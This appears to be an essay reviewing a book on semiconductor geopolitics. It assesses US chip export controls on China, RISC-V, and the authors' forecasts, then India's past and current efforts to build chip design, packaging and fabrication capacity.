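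More recent Chinese policy looks like a direct response. Modern Diplomacy reports that Beijing now requires companies to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment, and that Chinese AI companies have not been ordering the H200. A quota guarantees Chinese toolmakers customers they would have struggled to win while chipmakers could freely buy better foreign machines. This does not make their machines good, but toolmakers need customers and practice to improve.

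Supporters of the controls can accept most of this and still argue that the aim is to delay China. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best reply. The US moves first because it dominates the technology, and its restrictions leave China with only costly replies. On this view, Chinese spending on substitutes is partly a sign that the controls are working, since China could have used the money elsewhere. An issue brief from the Kautilya School of Public Policy links the restrictions to falls in Chinese chip output and to more state investment.

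SMIC's achievement also looks less impressive beside TSMC's. In 2022, when SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips, TSMC was starting production at 3 nanometres, two generations ahead. Without extreme ultraviolet light, a chipmaker has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. If AI is advancing quickly, keeping China a few years behind in the best processors could matter a lot to Washington even if China eventually catches up.

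This is a good argument for controls on machinery but a weaker one for other controls. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) studied past attempts to withhold nuclear, space, defence and computing technology, and concluded that success depends on several conditions that rarely occur together. Mayar would keep the strictest rules for the most advanced design software, equipment and manufacturing, which China finds hardest to replace, and leave most civilian trade alone. That seems about right, because broad controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace even the foreign products they would otherwise have kept buying.

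### Open designs

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out. Most laptops use x86, which belongs to Intel, and most phones use one from the British company Arm. Researchers at the University of California developed another, RISC-V, which is free for anyone to use. Kotasthane and Manchi argue that open instruction sets like RISC-V weaken American control, because Washington cannot easily withhold something that is already public.

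The foundation that manages RISC-V, an open-source chip architecture, moved from the US to Switzerland in late 2019 after members including Huawei, Alibaba and Qualcomm raised concerns about American trade restrictions. India also backs RISC-V. American lawmakers have still looked for ways to restrict China's access to it, which Kotasthane thinks defeats the purpose of open source.

Kumar agrees that the US can do little to block RISC-V but thinks the book overrates open-source hardware as a whole. In his view, open-source hardware is where open-source software was twenty years ago. Hardware companies guard their designs closely, and an open design that performs as well as the best commercial ones is still some time away.

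Kumar's argument is stronger. An instruction set is only a list of commands, and a company that adopts RISC-V still has to design a processor, buy software to lay it out and find a fab to make it. The US can interfere at each of those later stages, and TSMC cannot supply Huawei whichever instruction set Huawei uses. Some open projects cover the later stages too. A Google programme published the technical files for one American fab, and DARPA has funded open design software, though Manchi concedes that such software is limited to very basic chips. RISC-V usefully frees China from Arm's and Intel's licences, but China still depends on foreign design software and manufacturing, which are harder to replace.

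### The four forecasts

Kotasthane made four forecasts in February 2023. Judging by the passages Bhattacharjee quotes, the book repeats some of them almost word for word.

He expected trade wars to be mainly about technology. He argued that nuclear weapons discourage large wars and that countries trade too much to separate their economies completely, but that governments do not yet know how much harm a split in technology would do and are willing to try one. The bargaining of 2025 mostly supports his view, since AI chips were among the main things at stake. But China's strongest leverage was its supply of minerals, which depends on refining methods he calls old.

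His forecast that rivalry "might produce" sudden breakthroughs this decade is too vague to be proved wrong. The obvious candidate is SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. Making it with older machines was remarkable, but SMIC was catching up to a level TSMC had already passed, so the chip isn't the kind of leap he compares to the aftermath of Sputnik.

He was more accurate in expecting technology companies to move closer to their governments. As late as November 2021, Intel was investing in a Chinese design-software company and hoping to build a fab in Chengdu, but it dropped the fab after Washington announced its chip subsidies. The missing H200 orders suggest that Chinese companies are complying with their government too. But "alignment" overstates some of this, since Nvidia lobbied to keep selling to China, and companies may obey their governments without sharing their aims.

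The last forecast was selective cooperation among friendly countries. Kotasthane calls this plurilateral, to distinguish it from arrangements open to every country, like the United Nations. He had already argued for it in *Siliconpolitik* (2021), a paper proposing a chip partnership within the Quad (the US, India, Japan and Australia). Each member has its own strength in the supply chain, so together they could do more than any could alone.

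Governments have announced a lot of cooperation, most recently through Pax Silica, an American initiative to bring partners together across the whole supply chain, from minerals to AI models. Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026) supports the idea but finds that the plan contains many vague announcements and little policy that anyone could carry out. Kotasthane's forecast also did not anticipate a risk that Teer warns about, that Washington might strike deals with Beijing that help American exporters while keeping the legal power to block European ones. Partners will be slow to depend on one another if they expect the largest of them to do that.

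Kotasthane also had a hunch that governments would find self-sufficiency futile and gradually return to trading with China, though probably not for two to four years. Washington did reopen some sales within about two years, but it did so under pressure from China's mineral restrictions, not during a slump as he had expected. By May 2026, Chinese orders for the H200 had still not come. His hunch depended on China still wanting to buy when America was ready to sell, which becomes less likely the longer Chinese companies spend building substitutes.

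## India's attempts to make chips and the book's advice

Unlike China, which could answer American controls by improving fabs it already had, India has never had a fab that sells chips on a commercial scale. In their chapter "India is an Enigma", Kotasthane and Manchi count three attempts to establish one, first by state companies, then by private investors, and since 2021 through large subsidies.

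### The state companies

Bharat Electronics, a government company, began making transistors in 1959 and later made integrated circuits. Another government company, Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL) in Chandigarh, started producing chips in 1984 with a 5,000-nanometre process. Kotasthane told Schneider and Ottinger that SCL got technology from an American company, worked with Rockwell and Hitachi, and reached 800 nanometres, which put it only a few years behind the world's best.

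SCL then fell behind because it could not pay for new factories. It made small numbers of specialised chips for the space and nuclear programmes, and Kotasthane says armed forces need only a few thousand chips a year. India's space programme could succeed on government orders alone because it was cheap. Its annual budget is still under $1 billion, according to Kotasthane, while TSMC's first plan for Arizona cost $12 billion.

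Kotasthane concludes in The Seen and the Unseen that governments should never run semiconductor companies. Besides lacking a mass market, SCL had no competition at home. Officials thought it wasteful to fund two chipmakers, so they told Bharat Electronics to stop making chips and left the work to SCL. Both companies struggled to import the machines they needed because the government was trying to save foreign exchange. By the time they had a product ready, Indian customers could buy a better one from abroad.

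The Soviet Union made similar mistakes at Zelenograd, its chipmaking city. Funding rose and fell with each government's priorities, and the armed forces were the only customer. Zelenograd got much of its equipment and raw material through smuggling, so supplies were unreliable.

Taiwan's government was also heavily involved, but it did not try to run the industry as a single company. Its laboratory, the Electronics Research and Service Organization, spun off several private firms, and TSMC, UMC and Powerchip (PSMC) competed with one another. Taiwan and Bharat Electronics had received technology from the same American company, RCA. But Chris Miller pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that Taiwan was already packaging chips for foreign companies by the 1980s, so it was easy to persuade them that it could make chips too. India lacked that base and was trying to start with the more advanced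 work.

These comparisons are better evidence against isolation than against state ownership. SCL was state-owned, had no rival and could not import freely, so its failure does not show which of these mattered most. Kotasthane's example of the carmaker Maruti suggests that imports mattered a lot. Maruti also began as a government company, but it had special permission to import components and technology, and it did well. Making cars takes far less capital than making chips, though, so Maruti does not prove that SCL would have survived with the same permission.

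### Private plans, then subsidies

India opened up its economy in 1991, and the government later tried to attract private chipmakers. It offered incentives in 2007 and got no response, according to The Hindu (2023). It made a second offer in 2012. Officials spent more than two years approaching almost every major fab company, and the cabinet approved two consortia, but neither built a fab. One of them joined the Indian company Jaiprakash Associates with IBM and Israel's TowerJazz.

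Kotasthane and Manchi blame unpredictable taxes and policy, poor infrastructure and trade barriers. A fab earns nothing for its first few years, so investors have to trust that the rules will not change. That became difficult when India changed its law to tax a Vodafone deal that had already been completed. Before a national goods and services tax replaced the states' separate systems, companies also needed a warehouse in every state. Kotasthane told Agarwal that some firms sent goods from Tamil Nadu to neighbouring Kerala through Sri Lanka because it was cheaper.

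This explains some failures better than others. India changed the tax law in 2012 and began raising import duties around 2015, so neither can have put off investors in 2007. The global financial crisis probably did more damage to that attempt. The government had also offered too little money, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is India Ready for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023).

In India's third attempt, the cabinet approved a programme worth 760 billion rupees, then about $10 billion, in December 2021 (Firoz, 2026, *India's chip push*). The government eventually offered half of a project's capital cost upfront, whereas earlier schemes had promised to reimburse companies later. Kotasthane thinks this was meant to overcome the lack of trust, since few companies would wait five years for the money. India also had a bigger market by then, and companies such as Apple were having phones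 assembled there.

The American memory chipmaker Micron was the first big company to accept, with a $2.75 billion packaging and testing plant at Sanand in Gujarat. The central and state governments agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the cost, or roughly $1.9 billion. Micron expected to create 5,000 jobs, so each job would cost the public about 32 million rupees ($385,000), according to Outlook Business' *$10 Billion Bet*.

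Kotasthane sees the size of the subsidy as a sign of how hard it still is to run a large factory in India. Cost per job is a harsh measure of the subsidy, because it leaves out jobs at suppliers and any value in showing other companies that a plant can succeed. But because the public is paying 70 per cent of the cost, Micron's decision is weak evidence that India had become an attractive place to package chips.

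### Designers without products

India is already strong in chip design. It has about a fifth of the world's chip designers according to Shree Kumar, or about 30 per cent according to Carnegie Endowment's *Stephen Ezell on Cultivating a Robust Semiconductor Environment*. Texas Instruments opened an office in Bangalore in 1985, and by the time Kotasthane joined, engineers there were planning whole chips as well as doing routine work. Nearly all the ten largest chip companies now have a design centre in India.

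Many of the rules that held back manufacturing did not apply to chip design. India made it hard for large factories to hire and fire workers, and by the 1990s it reserved the making of some products, including some electronics, for small firms. Software companies came under a lighter law for shops and offices, and Kotasthane says officials thought them too unimportant to restrict. Chip design developed alongside them in Bangalore.

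Kumar quotes the book as saying that by 2010 India was ahead of China in the complexity of the chips it designed, but that "not much IP belongs to Indian companies". Most of India's chip design engineers work for the Indian offices of foreign companies, or for Indian firms that supply engineers to those companies project by project.

In the Scroll.in extract, Kotasthane and Manchi call India's engineering talent its only geopolitical lever in chips, though a potential and indirect one. Other countries are short of engineers, but it is hard to use people as leverage in a crisis. The authors want Indian engineers to become essential to every chip company, at every stage of production.

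Even calling the leverage India gets from its chip engineers "indirect" may overstate it. If India stopped them from working for Qualcomm or Nvidia, it would put its own citizens out of work, and it has even less control over those who have moved to Arizona. The engineers in India could help protect the country from sanctions, since American companies with thousands of staff in Bangalore have good reason to oppose them. That is useful, but it would not help India put pressure on anyone else.

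Kotasthane would still put design first, because it needs little capital and India already does it well. The government's scheme for design companies aimed to foster a hundred firms but had selected only seven by July 2023. Kotasthane supported opening it to foreign-owned companies that design chips in India, because Indian investors put little money into chip design firms. He expected some engineers at the foreign-owned companies to leave and start Indian ones, as had happened in software.

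ANI's *Semicon 2.0* (2026), an interview with the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, reports 40 chip design start-ups by June 2026. The scheme may not have selected all of them, and 40 would be well short of the goal even if it had. The government has since moved towards Kotasthane's position. In September, Narendra Modi said it was changing the rules so that international companies could collaborate with Indian start-ups and design companies.

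Kumar wants a big push in research so that India has chip products of its own. Kotasthane and Manchi also want more public research spending, in the hope that companies will then spend more themselves. In his 2026 interview with Agarwal, Kotasthane suggested funding open-source alternatives to CUDA, the software that keeps many AI developers tied to Nvidia's chips. This work would suit India's programmers and wouldn't require a fab.

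### Packaging plants and tariffs

Of the factory stages, Kotasthane and Manchi were most excited about packaging, because packaging needs low-skilled workers and India has plenty of them. Customers were also looking for alternatives to Chinese packaging companies. But when the book came out, almost no foreign company except Micron had shown much interest.

That had changed by September 2026, when five of the 12 projects the government had approved were in commercial production, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). A New Indian Express article, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026), names the five, all of which package and test chips made elsewhere. The table lists these five and three of the other approved projects.

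| Company | Place | Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Sanand, Gujarat | Packaging and testing | Producing since February |
| Kaynes | Sanand, Gujarat | Packaging and testing | Producing since March |
| CG Semi | Sanand, Gujarat | Packaging and testing | Producing since July |
| CDIL | Mohali, Punjab | Packaging and testing | Producing since September |
| Suchi Semicon | Palsana, Gujarat | Packaging and testing | Producing since September |
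| Tata | Morigaon, Assam | Packaging and testing | Not among the five producing in September |
| HCL and Foxconn | Near Jewar, Uttar Pradesh | Display-driver chips | Not among the five producing in September |
| Tata and PSMC | Dholera, Gujarat | Fab | Under construction |

CG Semi's plant cost $870 million and will package 200 million chips a year at first (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026). Production began 27 months after groundbreaking (Prokerala, *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*, 2026). Many of the plant's operators are young women from poorer states such as Bihar and Jharkhand, whom the company sent to Malaysia for training. This is close to what Kotasthane and Manchi hoped for.

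They had also argued that India's high tariffs were holding it back. Packaging plants and fabs import most of what they work on. Kotasthane points out that chips are Taiwan's largest import as well as its largest export. India stayed out of the 2015 extension of the world agreement that abolishes tariffs on many electronic goods. Taiwan also brought a case against India at the World Trade Organization over duties India had already promised to cut. The rules hurt Indian design firms too, since many of them can't import second-hand tools.

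When Kotasthane spoke to Agarwal in 2026, he still listed better trade policy among the things Indian manufacturing lacked. He also said that no Taiwanese packaging firm had come to India, and this time he stressed labour law. Taiwanese firms usually run two 12-hour shifts a day, while India requires three eight-hour shifts, which means hiring more people in a business with very thin margins. He would let states and workers decide for themselves, though workers who badly need a job may have little choice. Two Taiwanese companies are, however, partners in Indian projects: Foxconn in the one at Jewar and PSMC in the fab at Dholera.

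Five plants opened without the reforms that Kotasthane and Manchi thought so important. If they meant that companies would not come without those reforms, their warning was too strong, but they may still be right that attracting companies this way is expensive. A government can offset a lot of bad policy by paying half the cost of a factory, but it has to keep paying until the policy improves.

### Which fab, and for whom

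Kotasthane and Manchi recommend a trailing-edge fab using a 40-nanometre process, which was about fifteen years old when they wrote. Kumar would have preferred 28 nanometres, because those chips are more efficient and have more uses. Tata publicly promised 28 nanometres for the fab it is building at Dholera with PSMC's technology. But Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, that the plant will begin with 90 nanometres.

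Both sides of that argument were more ambitious than Tata's first step, but a plant using an older process can still be useful. webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that Tata is preparing to make MOSFETs, simple transistors that often switch power, for the chipmaker Nexperia. Starting with an easier process is sensible if learning to run fabs takes as long as Kotasthane believes, though Kumar is right that 28 nanometres would be worth more to India in the long run.

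Kumar objects more sharply to Kotasthane and Manchi's proposal that the government put new money into SCL so that the armed forces can get chips from a source they trust. Kumar finds this inexplicable given what they write about state-run chipmakers, and thinks a private fab in India could supply the chips more efficiently.

The security argument is that India is open to coercion as long as it imports its chips, and that a foreign supplier could tamper with them or cut them off in a war. In 2023, Kotasthane told Varma that none of India's defence equipment would have Indian-made chips. Older processes can meet most of the need, according to an article in Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The article also suggests building a couple of small fabs for other semiconductor materials, mainly under government control but run commercially.

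The proposal is less inconsistent than Kumar makes it sound. SCL failed to start a commercial industry, but a plant that makes a few thousand chips a year for the army doesn't need to. A private foundry might not want such small orders. However, SCL would still have no competitor and no other income, so its chips would probably become expensive and dated again. The proposal makes sense as insurance on a small budget, and Dholera should be allowed to bid for whatever it can make.

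### Building the whole chain

According to the Press Information Bureau, India is building up every stage of the chip industry, from design to equipment and materials, so that it can help shape future technologies. A foreword to NITI Aayog's roadmap calls for an industry that is "resilient, globally competitive and strategically sovereign". Nearby suppliers also make a fab easier to run, because it uses large amounts of very pure chemicals. Fujifilm plans to invest about 7 billion rupees in a materials plant at Dholera, and Sumitomo Chemical will supply acids and solvents and look into making them in Gujarat.

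The second phase of the programme, Semicon 2.0, has a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees ($13.2 billion), according to India Briefing. That is little more than a quarter of what TSMC's new plant in Taichung will cost, and India is spreading it over design, machines, materials, fabs, packaging, research and training. Making the chemicals looks achievable, but making advanced machinery does not, given how long ASML took to develop its best machine. It is also hard, for now, to call a fab "sovereign" when it relies on a Taiwanese process and Japanese chemicals.

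In *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (2026), Kotasthane nevertheless approves of the plan on the whole. He notes that it combines four previously separate schemes into one, with six pillars and ten categories. His approval is a little surprising, because in 2023 he thought the government had its priorities wrong and should concentrate on design. Design is now one of the six pillars, but there is no sign that it takes priority over the others.

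Kotasthane and Manchi had also asked for a single twenty-year roadmap instead of twenty separate one-year plans. Kumar found this persuasive but thought their proposals were too broad for anyone to act on. The government has moved partway toward a longer timeline. Kaur (2026) reported in *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 May Get 12-Year Run* that in May 2026 the government was considering a 12-year term for the second phase instead of five years.

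### The authors' best and worst cases

At the end of his 2023 interview with Varma, Kotasthane described his hopes and fears for India over the next ten years. In his best case, private investors with some government help would start one fab, and India would begin to learn the process and find a speciality, perhaps in semiconductors made from materials other than silicon. Indians would make up most of the design staff at chip companies around the world, and some would come home to start their own companies.

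In his worst case, the government would pay for a fab without making it any easier to do business, and the fab would fail. Politicians would then avoid the industry for a decade, and investors would be as frightened as they were after the Vodafone case.

After three years, India is somewhat closer to the best case. Construction of the fab at Dholera is well advanced, and another company, Crystal Matrix, plans to make gallium nitride displays there. Chip design is further behind, with a few dozen start-ups but no well-known Indian chip. But the worst case also begins with a heavily subsidised fab and unfinished reforms. The fab will have to sell chips for several years before anyone can tell which case India is in.
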